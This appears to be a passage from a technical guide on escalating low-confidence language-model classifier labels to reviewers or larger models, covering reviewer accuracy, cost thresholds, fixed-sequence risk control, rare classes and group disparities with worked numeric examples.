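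Real scores did better than this worst case. The tests used a pool of eight models and nine scores, most of them based on token probabilities. Two-model policies beat the best single model available for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 points across five benchmarks. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. A team with a well-chosen second stage therefore has little reason to add another model after it.

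Some teams have several possible second stages and want to use the confidence score to choose between them. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-120b attempt 4,181 competition maths problems in four ways, each using more computation than the last. The model answered directly, corrected its own answer, worked through separate planning, solving and reviewing roles, or joined a discussion among several copies of itself. After the direct answer, they asked the model for the probability that the answer was right.

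This probability predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.885. It was much less useful for predicting which resource-intensive method a problem needed. For 4.2% of the problems, the group discussion was the only method that worked, and ranking problems by this probability identified them with an average precision of 0.10. None of the four methods solved another 7.3%, so using more resources on them did not help.

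The researchers also tested a simple rule on 423 held-out problems. The rule used the direct answer when the model's confidence, stated before answering, was at least 70, and self-correction otherwise. It solved 78.0% of the problems with 45,000 tokens per problem. Yang and colleagues report a worse result, 73.8% with 71,300 tokens, when the same model chose among the methods itself. But self-correction on every problem solved 78.5% with 47,600 tokens, so the rule saved only about 5% of the tokens.

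### How accurate reviewers are on hard items

Studies of escalation to people often assume that the reviewer is always right. dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, looked at tweets posted during disasters such as earthquakes and floods. A language model decided whether each tweet was relevant to humanitarian aid or, in a second task, what type of information it contained. The 20% of tweets with the lowest stated confidence then formed a "check set" for a disaster manager. The researchers measured the result by effective accuracy:

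effective accuracy = share of tweets kept × model's accuracy on them + share of tweets checked × reviewer's accuracy on them

With the reviewer's accuracy set to 100%, checking raised GPT-4o's accuracy on relevance from 76% to 92% for a cyclone in Vanuatu. Three of the four models tested beat a random check set for every disaster. The fourth, Mistral 7B, failed to do so for the Vanuatu cyclone.

No disaster manager took part, and dela Cruz and colleagues say their estimates are likely too optimistic. How much this matters depends on how many errors the check set contains. For the Vanuatu cyclone, GPT-4o gained 16 points from checking 20% of the tweets, which means about 80% of the checked labels were wrong, so even a careless reviewer would improve on them. In the second task, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on tweets about an earthquake in Italy rose from 92% to 94%. Only about 10% of those checked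 labels were wrong, and a reviewer less than 90% accurate would have made the result worse. When the researchers read some of the check sets from this task, they found many tweets that fitted more than one category, and a reviewer might get these wrong too.

People can do much worse on escalated items than their usual accuracy suggests. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked participants whether an animal was present in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Individual volunteers had matched the consensus label on 96.1% of the images used to design the deferral policy. In the experiment, participants judged 80 images that the policy would have deferred to a person and were right on about 60%.

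The researchers chose the 80 images so that the AI model was right on exactly half, so 60% is a poor estimate for deferred images in general. The participants were also different from the original volunteers. Still, a drop of this size is a strong reason to measure reviewers' accuracy on escalated items instead of relying on their average.

### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees the classifier's label may simply accept it. Bondi and colleagues varied the message beside each photograph to include the model's decision to defer, its prediction, both, or neither. Participants were most accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but didn't know its prediction.

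In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect among 259 clinicians who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of three conditions, and an AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100. On the decisions where the model tended to be wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw the model's wrong scores.

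Another group saw a message that the model "defers to you" instead of the wrong scores. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians missed more needed treatments than they had without AI. They may have taken the missing score as a hint that the condition was absent, although the study doesn't establish the reason. All the clinicians completed their cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could also explain some of the change from that baseline.

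Telling people about the model's deferral improved accuracy in the wildlife study but increased one kind of error in the clinical study. The clinical study also used the true diagnoses to help decide when to withhold the model's scores, which made those decisions more accurate than any real confidence score would. A team therefore has to test its reviewers with the screen they will use. Decisions the reviewers made earlier, without the classifier, may not predict what they will do as a second stage.

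Suggested labels don't necessarily save time either. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled texts for subjective tasks, with or without a language model's suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers scored the model against these assisted labels, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose by as much as 0.56 for some labels. A team that evaluates its classifier on labels from reviewers who saw its suggestions will likewise overestimate its performance.

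The safest default is to hide the label and the score until the reviewer has decided. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project to label texts in several languages, showed annotators the model's output only after they had made a first judgement. This kept the human labels independent but still let annotators use the output to find things they had missed. The extra step takes time, so it suits items where an error would have serious consequences.

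Fatigue could lower accuracy further. Each clinician judged nine cases and each wildlife participant judged 80 images, and neither experiment was designed to test the effect of a full day's work. A team can check for fatigue by placing items with known labels at random points in the queue and comparing reviewers' error rates early and late in a shift.

### When a review is worth its cost

Once the team knows how accurate its reviewers are, it can decide which items are worth escalating. Let *p* be the chance that the classifier's label is wrong and *r* the chance that the reviewer would be wrong on the same kind of item. Accepting the label costs, on average, *p* × the cost of an error. Escalating it costs one review plus *r* × the cost of an error. Escalation is therefore cheaper when:

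*p* > *r* + cost of a review ÷ cost of an error

Suppose an error in the invented example costs 50, a review costs 2, and reviewers are wrong 3% of the time. The team should then escalate an item when the chance of an error exceeds 0.03 + 2 ÷ 50, or 7%. It should therefore accept labels scored 0.95, which are wrong 5% of the time, and escalate those scored 0.90, which are wrong 10% of the time. The reliability table's intervals for these two rows, 3.9% to 6.5% and 7.3% to 13.6%, lie on either side of 7%, so sampling error is unlikely to change either decision.

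Adding up the costs for all 2,000 items confirms that 0.95 is the best threshold:

| Policy | Errors accepted | Reviews | Reviewers' errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 7,800 | 0 | 0 | 7,800 |
| Threshold 0.90 | 4,650 | 500 | 375 | 5,525 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 2,900 | 1,200 | 900 | 5,000 |
| Threshold 0.99 | 150 | 3,400 | 2,550 | 6,100 |
| Review everything | 0 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |

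The rule extends Chow's approach of weighing errors against rejections by adding a term for the reviewer's mistakes. Without that term, the threshold can be wrong. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a system that passes questions from a small model to a large one and then to a human expert. The paper minimises a weighted sum of the system's errors, its computing cost and the share of questions that reach the expert, and assumes that the expert is always right. In the invented example, that assumption would lower the cut-off from 7% to 4% and make it seem worthwhile to escalate the labels scored 0.95. The team would raise the threshold to 0.99 and expect to pay 3,550, but would actually pay 6,100.

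If reviewers are wrong on 12% of the escalated items, the cost at a threshold of 0.95 rises from 5,000 to 7,700, barely less than accepting everything. The team can do somewhat better by looking at each score separately. Suppose that the reviewers' 72 errors are spread like this:

| Score | Items | Classifier's error rate | Reviewers' error rate | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 350 | 10% | 8% | 2 points |
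| 0.85 | 150 | 18% | 12% | 6 points |
| 0.70 | 70 | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| 0.60 | 30 | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

A review costs 4% as much as an error, so it is worth doing only if it reduces the chance of an error by more than 4 percentage points. Reviewing the items scored 0.90 no longer reduces it by that much. If the team lowers the threshold to 0.90, it escalates 250 items and the total cost falls to 7,350. Better instructions for the reviewers would save far more than any change of threshold.

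When the second stage is a model, a call may cost so little relative to the harm from an error that the team can escalate whenever the second stage is more likely to be right about the item. If one kind of error does more harm than the other, the team should weigh them separately. Escalation can change the mix of errors as well as their number, as it did when the clinicians missed more treatments when the model deferred.

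Review time also needs to be measured on escalated items, since they tend to take longer. In the Khan Academy study, annotators spent more time on decisions where they disagreed, and they took longer when Haiku was less confident (a rank correlation of −0.43 between confidence and time). Larger models can also take longer on escalated items. When Hossen and colleagues escalated half of their items, the computing time they saved compared with using only the larger model ranged from 32% down to 1%, partly because low-confidence inputs could be unusually long.

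Finally, each review can delay the others. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a system in which posts sent for review compete for the same reviewers, so the delay depends on how many posts the system escalates. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) likewise models a penalty for escalating to a busy expert that changes with the length of the queue.

Suppose 2,000 items arrive each day in the invented example and reviewers can handle 500. A threshold of 0.95 sends them 600, so after ten days 1,000 items are waiting, which is two days' work. If reviewers are wrong 3% of the time and the delay adds 2 to the cost of each review, the cut-off rises from 7% to 0.03 + 4 ÷ 50, or 11%. The team should then accept the labels scored 0.90 for now. Reviewers would receive 250 items a day and clear the backlog in four days, after which the threshold could return to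 0.95 until the queue builds up again.

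## Setting a threshold that meets a stated error limit

A team can compare the costs of errors and reviews to find the threshold with the lowest total cost. Many teams instead work to a fixed error limit, such as a promise that at most 5% of accepted labels will be wrong. They need a threshold that keeps the true selective risk within that limit over all the traffic the classifier will handle. A labelled sample gives only an estimate of that risk, so they have to allow for sampling error when choosing the threshold.

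### Two rules that often miss the limit

The simplest rule is to set the threshold equal to the target accuracy, so a team that wants 95% accuracy accepts every label scored 0.95 or higher. This rule fails if the scores are overconfident.

The other common rule is to compute the observed error rate at each threshold on labelled data and choose the lowest threshold that meets the limit. But that threshold may have met the limit by luck. When thresholds are closely spaced, the observed rate at the chosen one only just meets the limit, and the true rate is about as likely to be above the limit as below it.

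Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, tested both rules on the language models of that time. The models judged which of two summaries was better, and a judgement counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of human annotators. The target was 90% agreement. In each of 1,000 random splits of the data, the researchers chose thresholds on 500 labelled items and measured agreement on the test items:

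| Rule | Judge | Items accepted | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold equal to the target | GPT-4-turbo | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Lowest threshold that passes | GPT-4-turbo | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| The researchers' procedure | Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The researchers designed their procedure to succeed at least 90% of the time. It used a cascade of three judges, so the small difference in coverage between the last two rows doesn't show how much coverage a single judge would lose to gain the extra reliability.

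On two other datasets, with targets of 85% and 80%, setting the threshold equal to the target met the target in only 0.1% and 2.4% of splits. Using the lowest passing threshold met it in 54.4% and 56.5%, close to the even odds expected from sampling error. A newer model might have a better confidence score, but that wouldn't change those odds.

### Testing from the highest threshold down

Jung and colleagues chose their thresholds by fixed-sequence testing, a method from clinical trials. For one classifier, the steps are:

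1. Freeze the classifier, the prompt and the score. Fix the error limit, the confidence level and a list of candidate thresholds without looking at the threshold set.
2. Start with the highest threshold. Count the items it accepts in the threshold set and the errors among them.
3. Compute the upper confidence bound on selective risk (the Clopper–Pearson bound described earlier).
4. If the bound is at or below the limit, the threshold passes, and the next lower one is tested in the same way. If the bound is above the limit, stop.
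5. Use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, escalate everything.

Suppose the 2,000 items of the invented example are the threshold set and the team wants 95% confidence. The results for three possible limits are:

| Threshold | Errors among accepted items | Upper bound | 2% limit | 5% limit | 6% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 of 300 | 2.6% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 0.95 | 58 of 1,400 | 5.1% | Not tested | Fails | Passes |
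| 0.90 | 93 of 1,750 | 6.3% | Not tested | Not tested | Fails |
| Coverage | | | 0% | 15% | 70% |

With a 2% limit, the team can't accept anything, even though the observed error rate at 0.99 is 1.0%. Raising the limit from 5% to 6% increases coverage from 15% to 70%, because of the tie at 0.95.

Breaking that tie would help more than relaxing the limit slightly. If the team had decided in advance to rank the tied items by token probability, as described earlier, it could test a threshold that accepts 1,000 items with 17 errors. The upper bound on the error rate at that threshold is 2.5%, so the team could accept half of its items and still meet a 5% limit.

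*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) states the same test using a p-value. If the true risk at a threshold of 0.95 were exactly 5%, a sample of 1,400 accepted items would contain 58 or fewer errors about 8% of the time. This p-value is above the 5% allowed by the confidence level, so the threshold fails.

One version of the procedure in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) calculates an upper bound by adding √(ln(2 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (2 × accepted items)) to the observed error rate. This bound also works for partial errors, such as a form with some fields filled in wrongly. For labels that are simply right or wrong, it is looser than necessary, and at 0.95 it would give 7.8% instead of 5.1%.

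### Why several tests need no correction

Testing many thresholds normally raises the chance that at least one passes by luck. Fixed-sequence testing avoids this by stopping at the first failure.

Suppose some candidate thresholds have a true risk above the limit. The procedure tests the highest of these first, and it can choose one of them only if that first one passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit is therefore at most 5%, regardless of the number of candidates.

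*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a paper about electricity grids, gives this proof and notes that the tests don't have to be independent. The tests here are never independent, because each threshold accepts every item that the higher thresholds accept.

Balaji (2026) also proves, in *Certified by Abstention*, that the procedure is valid even if the risk doesn't rise steadily as the threshold falls. If the risk rises and then falls again, the procedure may stop too early, which reduces coverage but doesn't break the guarantee. Jung and colleagues, however, rely on the risk being "near-monotonic", which *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) describes as an assumption of their method.

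The team has to fix the list and its order in advance. The proof no longer applies if the team takes its candidates from the scores in the threshold set or begins at whichever threshold passes first. It can safely take its candidates from the development set. Balaji tried starting at the first threshold that passed, which raised average coverage from 21% to 43%, but had no proof that the result was valid.

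### The Bonferroni alternative

The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed chance of a mistake equally among all the candidates. With six thresholds and an overall 5%, the team tests each at 0.05 ÷ 6, or 0.83%, so every bound is higher:

| Threshold | Bound in a fixed sequence | Bound with Bonferroni, six thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 0.95 | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.90 | 6.3% | 6.7% |

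With a 3% limit, the team could accept the 300 items at 0.99 under fixed-sequence testing but nothing under Bonferroni. The Bonferroni correction becomes stricter as the number of candidates grows. *ShiftGuard*, the image-classification study, corrected for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With a 5% limit, a threshold with no observed errors then needs at least 171 accepted items to pass, instead of 59. With 250 labelled images, two of the five scores could not meet the limit at any threshold. With 1,000, the entropy score could accept 84.8% of the test images, and only 2.05% of those were wrong, so the correction left a wide margin below the limit.

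Unlike fixed-sequence testing, Bonferroni doesn't stop at a failure, so a team can use a lower threshold that passes even if a higher one fails. All its bounds also hold at the same time, so the team can choose the error limit after seeing them. With fixed-sequence testing, the team has to set the limit beforehand. If the team in the example saw that a 5% limit gave only 15% coverage and then switched to 6%, it could no longer claim 95% confidence from the fixed-sequence test. The Bonferroni bound of 5.6% would still support a threshold of 0.95.

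A third option is to choose one threshold on the development set and test it once on the threshold set. Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this with Bonferroni. Their system translated answers to maths problems into a formal language and accepted an answer only if enough of the evidence had a machine-checked proof. The acceptance rule had 125 possible settings, and they had 151 problems for testing it against a 15% error limit. Over 20 random partitions of the data, Bonferroni never certified a setting, whereas choosing one first and testing it once succeeded in 12 partitions.

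But a team that tests only one threshold can't fall back on another if it fails. In the invented example, a team with a 5% limit might well choose 0.95 on its development set. That threshold would then fail the test, at 5.1%, and the team would have to escalate everything, whereas the fixed sequence lets it avoid escalating 15% of cases.

### The least share a team must escalate

Some escalation is unavoidable if the classifier's overall error rate is above the limit, however good its confidence score is. Let *e* be the overall error rate, *L* the limit and *s* the share of items escalated. A perfect score would escalate only wrong labels, leaving errors equal to *e* − *s* of all items among an accepted share of 1 − *s*. The limit then requires:

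(*e* − *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*) ≤ *L*, so *s* ≥ (*e* − *L*) ÷ (1 − *L*)

In the invented example, *e* is 7.8%. With a 5% limit, the smallest share to escalate is (0.078 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or 2.9%, which is 59 of the 2,000 items. If all 59 had wrong labels, 97 errors would remain among the 1,941 accepted items, just under 5%.

The team's actual score is far from perfect, so a threshold of 0.95, which meets the limit on the observed error rate, escalates 30%. Meeting the limit with 95% confidence requires a threshold of 0.99, which escalates 85%. A better score could bring both figures closer to the 2.9% that a perfect score would escalate, but only a more accurate classifier or a looser limit could reduce that minimum. A team can calculate the minimum as soon as it knows the classifier's accuracy. If the minimum is more than its reviewers can handle, there is no point in testing confidence scores.

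### What the guarantee covers

If the threshold set is a random sample of the traffic that the policy will handle, the procedure guarantees with at least 95% confidence that the average error rate among accepted items from that traffic is no higher than the limit. This means that if the procedure were repeated on many such samples, it would choose a threshold whose error rate exceeds the limit for at most 5% of them.

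The guarantee covers the overall error rate among accepted items. An individual accepted label may still have less than a 95% chance of being right, and the error rate for a particular class of item or a single batch may exceed the limit. If the true overall error rate is 4%, a batch of 100 accepted items will contain more than five errors about one time in five.

Bourigault and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies to the complete frozen pipeline. For a language-model classifier, this includes the model version, prompt, sampling settings, parser, rule for failed calls and threshold. If any of these changes, or the traffic changes, the team needs to test again. Testing a second prompt on the same threshold set also uses up some of the allowed 5%, unless the team planned for both tests and divided the 5% between them.

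The error rate is measured against the reference labels. *CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used answers from a large model, GPT-5.5, as its reference labels, so its guarantee limits disagreement with GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 is wrong on 4% of records, a guarantee of 90% agreement with it guarantees only 86% accuracy.

A team with a fixed backlog can get a guarantee without assuming anything about future traffic. He et al. drew their labelled sample at random from the collection of documents they wanted to classify, so the guarantee applies to that collection, however varied it is. Their statistical test accounts for the number of unlabelled documents falling as more are labelled. For a continuing stream, they recommend drawing a new sample for each period.

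### Small threshold sets

With few labels, the procedure often certifies no threshold. To meet a 5% error limit at 95% confidence, a threshold must accept at least 59 labelled items, even if none are wrong. In the invented example, 15% of the items score 0.99, so the team would need almost 400 labelled items for that threshold to pass with no errors. With 200 labels, about 30 items would score 0.99. Even if all 30 were correct, the upper bound on the error rate would be 9.5%, so the test would stop at this first threshold.

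This problem can stop the procedure even when there is plenty of data overall. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) tested a system that silences false alarms in intensive care. In 15 of 18 runs, the strictest of 59 thresholds silenced no alarms, so the test had no data and the upper bound was 100%. An earlier version, which used fixed-sequence testing, certified none of the 45 combinations of data split and error limit.

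The remedy is to start at a lower threshold that is likely to accept enough items. Balaji developed a way to choose that starting point and tested it on seven small open-weight models solving school maths problems, with 67 to 158 labelled problems for each model. Starting at a threshold expected to accept only the minimum number of items needed to pass without errors worked badly, because a single error ended the test. He therefore used data kept separate from the threshold set to simulate starting points at one to four times that minimum, and picked the one that gave the highest coverage.

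He compared this procedure with a Bonferroni correction over up to 20 thresholds, using three confidence scores per model. When the error limit was three quarters of the model's error rate, average coverage was 16% with the new procedure and 5% with Bonferroni, counting trials with no certified threshold as zero. The new procedure had higher average coverage for all 21 combinations of model and score, but it certified a threshold in only 28% of trials, compared with 10% for Bonferroni.

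Another approach is to choose several starting points in advance. *I-CALM* (2026) runs a separate fixed sequence from each and divides the allowed chance of a mistake equally among the sequences. With two starting points, such as 0.99 and 0.95, each sequence would use 97.5% confidence.

A small threshold set can also make certification rare, and the few thresholds that are certified may then mostly come from lucky samples. The guarantee can still hold, because a test that certifies nothing counts as a success: a policy that accepts no labels can't break the limit. In one of Balaji's simulations, with 78 labelled items and a limit of half the base error rate, Bonferroni certified a threshold only 0.4% of the time, and 69% of those thresholds broke the limit. The overall failure rate was still only about 0.3%, far below the 10% allowed. Across his simulations, thresholds that broke the limit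 typically exceeded it by only 4% to 12% of its value, so with a 5% limit the error rate would be about 5.2% to 5.6%.

A team should therefore estimate its chance of certifying a threshold before it pays for labels. It can do this by simulating threshold sets with the error rates from its development set. In the invented example, if 4.1% of labels at the 0.95 threshold are wrong, the team would need about 2,600 labelled items for a roughly 50% chance of meeting a 5% limit there, and about 5,400 for an 80% chance.

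A better score can help more than a better statistical procedure. Balaji simulated a classifier that was wrong 16% of the time, with an error limit of 12%. About 500 labelled problems were enough to certify half of the answers on average when the score's AUROC was 0.76, but even 3,000 were not enough when it was 0.66. When Bourigault and colleagues replaced the model that translated problems into formal language with a more specialised one, Bonferroni certified 17 of 20 partitions, up from none.

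### Choosing several thresholds together

A policy may need more than one threshold because it has several stages or treats some labels differently. The more combinations of thresholds a team tries, the more likely one is to pass by luck.

Jung and colleagues divided the allowed chance of a mistake equally among their three judges. They first chose a threshold for the cheapest judge, then tested the next judge on the items the first had not accepted, and so on. If each judge's error rate is within the limit on the items it accepts, the error rate across all accepted items is also within the limit. This method is simple, but it holds each judge to the same limit. A team might save money by allowing slightly more errors at one stage and fewer at another.

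*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets two thresholds jointly. A language model first judges an answer from memory. If its uncertainty is too high, it searches the web and judges again, and if it is still too uncertain, the item goes to a person. The main method searches all pairs of thresholds and, among those whose upper bound on the error rate meets the limit, picks the pair with the highest coverage. The paper's proof covers only a pair fixed in advance, so it doesn't justify picking the best pair from the same data. The paper also reports a variant that does justify this, by applying a Bonferroni correction for every pair. With 100 candidates for each threshold there would be 10,000 pairs, and a 5% limit would need at least 238 error-free accepted items, compared with 59 for a pair fixed in advance.

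He and colleagues found a way to search threshold pairs with a smaller statistical correction. In their system, a small model first reads extracts from a document and then, if necessary, the whole document, before GPT-5.5 decides the remaining cases. They group the pairs by the first threshold and, within each group, test the second thresholds in a fixed sequence, starting with the strictest. They apply the Bonferroni correction only across the groups, then choose the cheapest pair that passed. With 100 groups of 100 pairs, the minimum number of error-free items would fall from 238 to 149, and adding more candidates for the second threshold would not increase it.

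On 13 document-filtering tasks, with a target of 90% agreement with GPT-5.5, the system built by He and colleagues sent an average of 14.6% of records to GPT-5.5 and matched the benchmark labels 93.8% of the time. It was more accurate than seven alternatives on 12 of the tasks. But the comparison used only one setting per system, so it doesn't show which would be cheapest at the same accuracy.

Another problem is that a single threshold can meet the error limit overall but exceed it for one label. Setting a separate threshold for each label solves this. Lazem and Teahan (2026), in *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, tested when a compressed medical model could replace the full version. The models accepted or rejected 2,500 pieces of information extracted from patient records, and the limit was 5% disagreement with the full model. With a single threshold, every model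 met the limit overall on the test data. But among the "reject" decisions that one compressed model was allowed to make, 17.4% disagreed with the full model. Its overall rate stayed within the limit because "accept" decisions were much more common.

Lazem and Teahan then set a separate threshold for each label and escalated every decision with a label that had no passing threshold. For three of the 11 models, this meant escalating all "reject" decisions. Two of them made too few such decisions to certify any threshold, and the third disagreed with the full model too often. A team that sets thresholds by label therefore needs enough labelled examples of each label, and it has to divide the allowed chance of a mistake among the labels for all the limits to hold at once.

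The same reasoning applies if a team promises a minimum coverage as well as a maximum error rate. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) gives one guarantee for selective risk, coverage and the policy's overall value. In the invented example, observed coverage at 0.95 is 70%, and its lower bound at 95% confidence is 68.3%. To promise a risk of at most 6% and a minimum coverage, with 95% confidence that both hold, the team could calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence. The team can estimate coverage much more precisely than risk, because every item in the threshold set counts towards coverage.

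## Failures that an average hides, and changes after launch

A certified threshold keeps the average error rate within a limit on traffic similar to the threshold set. The policy can still fail on a rare class or on one group of inputs, and it can stop working when the inputs, the model or the prompt change. A team that knows only the overall error rate from its original test will not notice these failures.

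### Rare classes

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are harmful. A moderation policy accepts 9,000 messages as harmless, and either labels the other 1,000 harmful or escalates them:

| | Accepted as harmless | Labelled harmful or escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 8,973 | 927 | 9,900 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,000 messages accepted as harmless, 27 were harmful, an error rate of 0.3%. But there were only 100 harmful messages in total, so the policy missed 27% of them. If a team reports only the 0.3% error rate, the policy will seem excellent.

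The first figure has several names. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* uses "false omission rate". In legal work, where teams search large collections for relevant documents, the same quantity is called elusion, according to *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021). Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, prove an identity that links it to the share of errors missed. Applied to harmful messages, it is:

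error rate among accepted messages = share of traffic that is harmful × share of harmful messages missed ÷ share of messages accepted

In the example, this gives 0.01 × 0.27 ÷ 0.9, or 0.3%. Even if the policy missed every harmful message, the result would be 0.01 ÷ 0.9, or 1.1%, which is still well below a 5% error limit.

The identity also explains why a low false omission rate on live traffic can hide a weakness that a balanced benchmark exposes. In one test in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, 44.4% of the prompts were harmful. Qwen3Guard, an open-weight safety classifier from Alibaba, accepted 95.1% of the harmless prompts, and 11.4% of the prompts it accepted were harmful, which implies that it missed about 15% of the harmful prompts. If only 1% of the prompts had been harmful, the same classifier with the same threshold would still have missed about 15%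 of them, but its false omission rate would have been about 0.16%.

A random audit of accepted items is a weak check on a rare class. If 0.3% of accepted messages are harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 41% chance (0.997^300) of including none. By the zero-error rule, finding none in 300 is compatible with a harmful rate of up to 1%, or 90 missed messages in every 9,000 accepted. With 90 missed and 73 caught, the policy would be missing more than half of the harmful messages.

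Two recent literature reviews show that a small audit can find few or no mistakes without ruling out many missed records. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) reports that none of 200 records checked from the 980,323 that its first screening step had not retained were eligible. If we treat the 200 as a simple random sample, up to 1.5% of the 980,323 could be eligible, or about 14,600 records. In *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), an audit of 207 records that a model had excluded found one mistake. This suggests about nine missed records among the 1,860 that nobody audited, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to about 50. The review estimates that nine missed records would add about four studies, enough to turn one of its narrow majorities, 42 of 83, into a minority. By the same reasoning, the top of the interval would add about 24 studies.

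Much larger samples still leave a wide range. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among legal teams on samples of 2,399 documents, the number that estimates elusion to within two percentage points. In the moderation example, 2,399 accepted messages would include about seven harmful ones. The 95% interval for the error rate would run from 0.12% to 0.60%, so the policy could be missing from 13% to 43% of the harmful messages. If the missed messages tend to have lower scores, sampling the lowest-scoring accepted messages more heavily and weighting the results as described earlier would narrow this range.

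For each label the classifier assigns, a team should therefore report the share of accepted labels that are wrong. It should also report, for each true class, the share of items that end up with a wrong accepted label. If the team promises to catch most harmful messages, the risk limit has to apply to this second figure.

The two labels need different review thresholds when their errors have different costs. Suppose a missed harmful message costs $500, a harmless message wrongly removed costs $20, and a review costs $2. Suppose reviewers also correct 90% of either kind of error and rarely make new ones. Reviewing a "harmless" label is worthwhile if the chance that it is wrong is above 2 ÷ (0.9 × 500), or 0.4%. For a "harmful" label, the cut-off is 2 ÷ (0.9 × 20), or 11%. With a single threshold for both labels, the team would miss too many harmful messages or review far too many removals.

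The fixed-sequence test described earlier can also certify a false omission rate. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, the observed rate on test data exceeded the limit in 7.8% of usable results with this test. With the two simpler rules, which Jung and colleagues had also found unreliable, it exceeded the limit in 42.0% and 51.7%. But the fixed-sequence test certified a usable threshold in only 153 of the 282 combinations of model, dataset and limit.

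### Groups of inputs

A similar problem arises when inputs differ in language, topic, source or length. Suppose that the 1,400 items accepted at 0.95 in the invented example of 2,000 items are in two languages:

| Language | Accepted items | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,260 | 38 | 3.0% |
| Portuguese | 140 | 20 | 14.3% |
| All | 1,400 | 58 | 4.1% |

This threshold passed the test for a 6% limit, but the error rate for Portuguese is more than twice that. Its whole 95% interval, 9% to 21%, is above the limit.

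If the team had planned in advance to set a threshold for each language, it could have met even a 5% limit. With the allowed 5% chance of a mistake split equally between the two tests, the upper bound for English at 0.95 is 4.1%, which passes. If 30 Portuguese items score 0.99 and none are wrong, the bound for Portuguese is still 11.6%, so no threshold passes and the team has to escalate all the Portuguese items. Coverage is 1,260 ÷ 2,000, or 63%, compared with 15% for a single threshold under the same limit.

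Raising a single confidence threshold doesn't necessarily help the group with the lowest accuracy. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers and BERT, an early language model, on five datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only the half of cases it was most confident about. But accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, a stricter threshold lowered accuracy in the worst group.

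Jones and colleagues chose datasets where models tend to rely on misleading cues. In CelebA, for example, hair colour is correlated with gender, and a model that relies on the correlation can be confidently wrong about people who don't fit it. When they trained models to be about equally accurate across groups before any threshold was applied, stricter thresholds helped every group. A team that only prompts a model can't retrain it this way, but the team can check its prompt for instructions or examples that lead to errors in one group.

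A group with a high error rate also makes the overall rate sensitive to the mix of inputs. If Portuguese items grew from 10% to 40% of the accepted items, selective risk would be 0.4 × 14.3% + 0.6 × 3.0%, or 7.5%. That is above the 6% limit, even though neither language has become harder to classify.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a change in the mix of questions in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They gave three small open-weight models multiple-choice science questions and set a 10% error limit with 95% confidence. They used each model's token probabilities to sort the questions into easy, medium and hard, chose the thresholds on an equal mix of the three, then tested them on a mix in which half the questions were hard.

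With one overall threshold, the observed error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. Not all of these failures were due to the change in mix, because the error rate also exceeded the limit in 9% to 11% of trials on the original mix. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the limit in any of the 500 trials. Because the definition of "hard" used the same score as the threshold, the researchers repeated the test with difficulty defined by a different model. The overall threshold then failed in 31% to 39% of trials across the three models.

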